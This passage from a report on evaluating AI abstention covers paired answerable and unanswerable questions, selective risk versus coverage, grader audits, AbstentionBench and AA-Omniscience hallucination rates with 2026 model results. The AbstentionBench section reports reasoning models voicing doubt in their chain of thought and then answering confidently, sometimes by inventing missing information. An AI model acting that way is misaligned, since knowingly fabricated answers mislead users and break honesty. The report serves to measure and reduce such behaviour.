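The test needs requests that the system should fulfill and requests that it should decline, and the two kinds should otherwise be as similar as possible. Kirichenko and colleagues paired school mathematics problems with copies that left out the information before the final question. For example, "Tom buys 4 boxes of 6 pencils. How many pencils does he have?" would become "How many pencils does he have?"

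These copies are much shorter than the originals, so a model could score well by declining short questions. Changing only one detail of the original avoids this problem, as in the Draw-or-Decline mazes, where a single blocked cell determines whether the model should decline.

A system does badly if it treats both requests in a pair the same way. A system that declines half of all requests at random will decline half of the unanswerable ones and attempt half of the answerable ones, but it will choose correctly on both requests in only a quarter of the pairs. The share of pairs handled correctly is therefore worth reporting.

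The test should also include questions that have correct answers the model probably can't give. A model may notice that a question leaves out a dog's weight, yet still invent a stranger's birthday when asked for it.

### Risk, coverage and false refusals

The next step is to plot selective risk against coverage for every cut-off. If the curve is flat, the confidence score doesn't separate right outputs from wrong ones. If risk rises again at the lowest coverage, some of the system's most confident outputs are wrong, and a stricter cut-off won't remove them.

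Risk at low coverage is often estimated from very few outputs. In the Qwen3-14B study, the simple filter with an 85% cut-off released one of 500 answers to the NQ-Open questions. That answer was wrong, so the selective risk was 100%. Even a system that releases 60 answers without an error could have a true risk of about 5%.

To count false refusals, the developer needs to know what the system would have produced. They can grade the outputs that a filter withheld, or repeat the questions to a model trained to abstain and require an answer. The GPT-4o experiment described earlier did this in effect, and abstaining removed about three right answers for every two wrong ones. Abstaining at that rate is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

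### Comparing with a simple baseline

An abstaining system is worth the extra work only if it beats always answering, always abstaining, and a simple filter with a cut-off tuned on a few hundred graded outputs. All four should be scored with the penalty for errors that applies in actual use.

A lead over the baseline can also be due to chance. The Qwen3-14B study checked this by resampling its questions and training runs 10,000 times. On TriviaQA, the learned selector beat the simple filter by 1.8 points per 100 questions, with a 99% interval of 1.0 to 2.6. Making the training reward depend on the stated cut-off appeared to add 3.6 points, but the interval ran from −2.2 to +8.4. With only three training runs per version, this larger gain could be due to chance.

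### Repeating the test on different data

The developer should then run the system unchanged on requests from another source. The Qwen3-14B study fitted its selector on TriviaQA and also tested it on NQ-Open.

| Cut-off | TriviaQA: coverage | Answers given that were right | NQ-Open: coverage | Answers given that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 41% | 84% | 15% | 54% |
| 85% | 21% | 89% | 4% | 66% |

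The answers a system gives should be correct more often than the cut-off requires. The answers on TriviaQA met this standard, but those on NQ-Open fell short of the required accuracy by 11 and 19 percentage points. Coverage, the share of questions answered, also dropped sharply, so the selector had detected some of the difficulty but not enough to meet the required accuracy.

The selector's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.79, so it still ranked answers fairly well, but the probabilities it gave them were too high. Recalibrating on a few hundred questions from the new source may be enough to fix that. The simple filter's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.65, which is harder to repair because recalibration doesn't improve the ranking.

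### Auditing the grader by hand

Large tests rely on a program or another model to grade the outputs, and grading mistakes can change the result. In the Qwen3-14B study, a program compared each answer with a list of accepted answers. A reviewer checked 150 outputs and found that 40 of the 62 the program had marked wrong were correct, as were all 64 it had marked correct. This shows that the program was too strict, but the figures don't give its overall error rate because the researchers chose the sample to be varied.

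A language model isn't necessarily a better grader than the program. The same researchers tried one, but it gave the expected verdict on only 44 of 56 test cases (79%), below their 90% standard, so they didn't use it.

Even a balanced grader blurs differences between systems. The observed abstention rate is

true rate × (1 − share of abstentions missed) + (1 − true rate) × share of answers mistaken for abstentions.

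The grader in AbstentionBench, the small model Llama 3.1 8B, agreed with human labels 88% of the time. If it mislabels 12% of abstentions as answers and 12% of answers as abstentions, a model that abstains on 20% of questions appears to abstain on 27%, and one that abstains on 80% appears to abstain on 73%. The gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 46. If the grader makes more mistakes on one system than on another, their order can even reverse.

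Shi and colleagues provide a good model for an audit. They gave three human graders a sample split evenly between the automatic grader's positive and negative verdicts, without revealing which model had produced each response or what the automatic grader had decided. The even split matters because a grader that always gave the same verdict would agree with people only half the time, even if the other verdict was rare in the full test. The reviewer in the Qwen3-14B study didn't see the original grades either, but worked alone from labels that ChatGPT had proposed, which may have influenced the result.

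### AbstentionBench

Kirichenko and colleagues built AbstentionBench by reviewing 82 existing datasets, keeping 16 general ones, and adding four sets of mathematics and science questions. The 20 datasets contain over 35,000 unanswerable questions. The main measure is recall, which is how often the model abstained on questions that called for it.

One study tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on a set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on MediQ, a medical dataset. Model size hardly mattered, since Llama 3.1 abstained about equally well with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters.

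Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were trained from. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before answering. The most surprising result was that they abstained 24% less on average, and the decline extended to mathematics and science, where reasoning training usually helps. Giving s1.1 more room to reason raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

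The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their chain of thought and then gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing information. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that such models internally recognise when a problem is unsolvable but fail to abstain.

Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the reward used in reasoning training harms abstention. They tested successive versions of Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved until the last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, when it got worse. The GracefulRL results described earlier support this explanation. That training also used mathematics but gave credit for abstaining, and its most cautious setting did well on AbstentionBench. Reasoning training therefore seems to harm abstention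 when it rewards only right answers.

The 24% figure comes from two pairs of old models, and the human check of the grader used responses from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, which are not reasoning models. The figure shouldn't be applied to current models. Anyone rerunning the test also needs to update some labels, because one dataset labels a question unanswerable if its answer has changed since the model's training data ended. A newer model may know the new answer or be able to find it through web search.

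A system prompt describing when not to answer made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often, with few additional unjustified abstentions.

### AA-Omniscience and its hallucination rate

AbstentionBench mostly covers questions that nobody could answer as asked. AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, covers difficult factual questions that have answers. Its current version has 3,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software, and the models can't use web search. According to Artificial Analysis, another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, grades each reply as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

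Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partial + not attempted).

The rate is therefore the share of questions the model didn't get right on which it gave a wrong answer. It isn't the share of all answers that are wrong, and two very different models can have the same rate:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 20 |
| Wrong | 25 | 40 |
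| Abstained | 25 | 40 |
| Hallucination rate | 25/50 = 50% | 40/80 = 50% |
| Selective risk | 25/75 = 33% | 40/60 = 67% |
| Right minus wrong | +25 | −20 |

Model A gives twice as many right answers as wrong ones, and Model B does the reverse.

The rate can rise when a model improves. If Model A learns the answers to 10 of the questions it used to skip, it gets 60 right and still gets 25 wrong, but its rate rises from 50% to 62.5%. A model can also get a very low rate by answering almost nothing. In September 2026, the lowest rate listed by Artificial Analysis was 1%, for the tiny MiniCPM5-1B.

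The hallucination rate is therefore useful only alongside accuracy. Artificial Analysis (2026) also reports a net score, the number of right answers minus wrong ones per 100 questions, which is the scoring rule from the section on cut-offs with L = 1. Its overall ranking of models gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the hallucination rate 5%, so guessing lowers a model's position somewhat.

### Results from autumn 2026

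On version 1.1, GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59% at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 50% at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' October report, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*. At high effort, the rates were 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

The published net scores let readers estimate how many answers were right and wrong. For example, Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and rate of 11% imply about 59% right and 5% wrong. The table adds Claude Fable 5.1, the most accurate model on the list in early November, and scores all three models at higher penalties, in points per 100 questions.

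| Model (effort) | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 3 | Score at L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 2 | −130 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65% | 17% | 17% | 48 | 13 | −91 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 45 | 18 |

The most accurate model ranks last once the penalty for a wrong answer equals the credit for a right one. Carbon outscores both Claude models once the penalty exceeds about half that credit. At L = 9, a program that always abstained would outscore both Claude models but not Carbon. As with the rescored SimpleQA results, stating the penalty in the prompt might change these scores.

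Gemini 4 Argon did even better on this measure, at 4%, but it wasn't among the top three by net score. Its net score was therefore at most 46, so it got at most about 49% right and didn't fully answer about half the questions or more. That may suit a user for whom errors are very harmful, but it isn't clearly better than Carbon for others.

Earlier results were much worse. When the test launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a rate of 88% for that model, which was then the most accurate, answering 53% of questions correctly. Google's newer models therefore differ mainly in how often they decline to guess.

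Comparisons over time need care, because Artificial Analysis replaced the original 6,000 questions in October 2026. It removed the 600 it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected others, and added new ones. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had reported a drop from 92% to 51% with the release of GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 59%, but on the new questions, so the higher figure doesn't show that the newer model guesses more.

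Memorised questions seem to be a minor problem. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions of version 1.1 differed by only 0.2 points on average.

Hallucination rates from other tests may measure something else. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% in its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, then changed it to 2% later the same day. Both are far below the 51% that Artificial Analysis measured, so a hallucination rate is hard to interpret without knowing the questions and formula used.

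### Testing images, video and scientific outputs

An equivalent test for a picture or video generator would need three groups of requests: ones the model handles well, possible ones it often gets wrong, and impossible ones. Unlike Draw-or-Decline, it should give credit for declining a possible request that the model would have gotten wrong. People should grade the withheld outputs too, so the developer can count false refusals.

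The main difficulty is deciding which outputs are right. The usual measures differ in how well they can stand in for correctness:

| Measure | Where it works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | Rough comparisons of many outputs | Misses wrong identities and small details |
| Distance to a reference | Restored images, robot video, measured proteins | Penalises valid alternatives; an average hides small errors |
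| Checks by a program | Mazes, chemical bonds, speech transcripts | Covers only what the rule covers |
| Human judges | Faults that a person can see | Slow; can't tell whether a convincing scan matches the patient |
| Model judges | Checklists, after a human audit | May share the generator's mistakes |

A checklist is the best way to grade most pictures and videos, provided the developer decides beforehand which failures make the output wrong. A model can do most of the grading if people audit it. Shi and colleagues' judge worked similarly, accepting any valid edit, even one that differed from the reference picture.

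CLIP similarity is too crude to decide whether a single picture is right, and a developer should check it against human grades before using it even for averages. It is also a poor test of a confidence score that itself uses CLIP, because both would miss the same errors and the score would look better than it is. The same problem arises when one vision-language model both scores confidence and grades the result.

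Distance to a reference is a more defensible measure for scientific outputs, because they often have a measurable answer. The references should be newer than the model's training data, and the developer has to convert the distance into a pass or fail, as biologists do with DockQ for protein complexes. The test should also include families of molecules or proteins that the developer didn't use to set the cut-off.

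Human grading limits the size of these tests. A difference of 5 percentage points in selective risk, such as 20% against 25%, could easily be due to chance if each system delivers 250 pictures, but probably isn't if each delivers 1,000.

Some tests of AI agents already let them give up. In AA-Briefcase, which asks for business documents such as spreadsheets and presentations, an agent can abandon a task that is truly impossible. The instructions forbid using this option "to escape difficulty", so it doesn't cover low confidence. Another test, Harvey LAB-AA, gives no credit for legal work that contains a serious hallucination. Submitting nothing also earns no credit, so an agent has no reason to hold back doubtful work.

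If users will see a confidence score, the test should also include users. One group could receive the outputs alone and another the outputs with their scores. The scores help if the second group rejects more of the wrong outputs without rejecting more of the right ones. If the scores only make people trust every output more, the developer should withhold doubtful outputs instead of labelling them.
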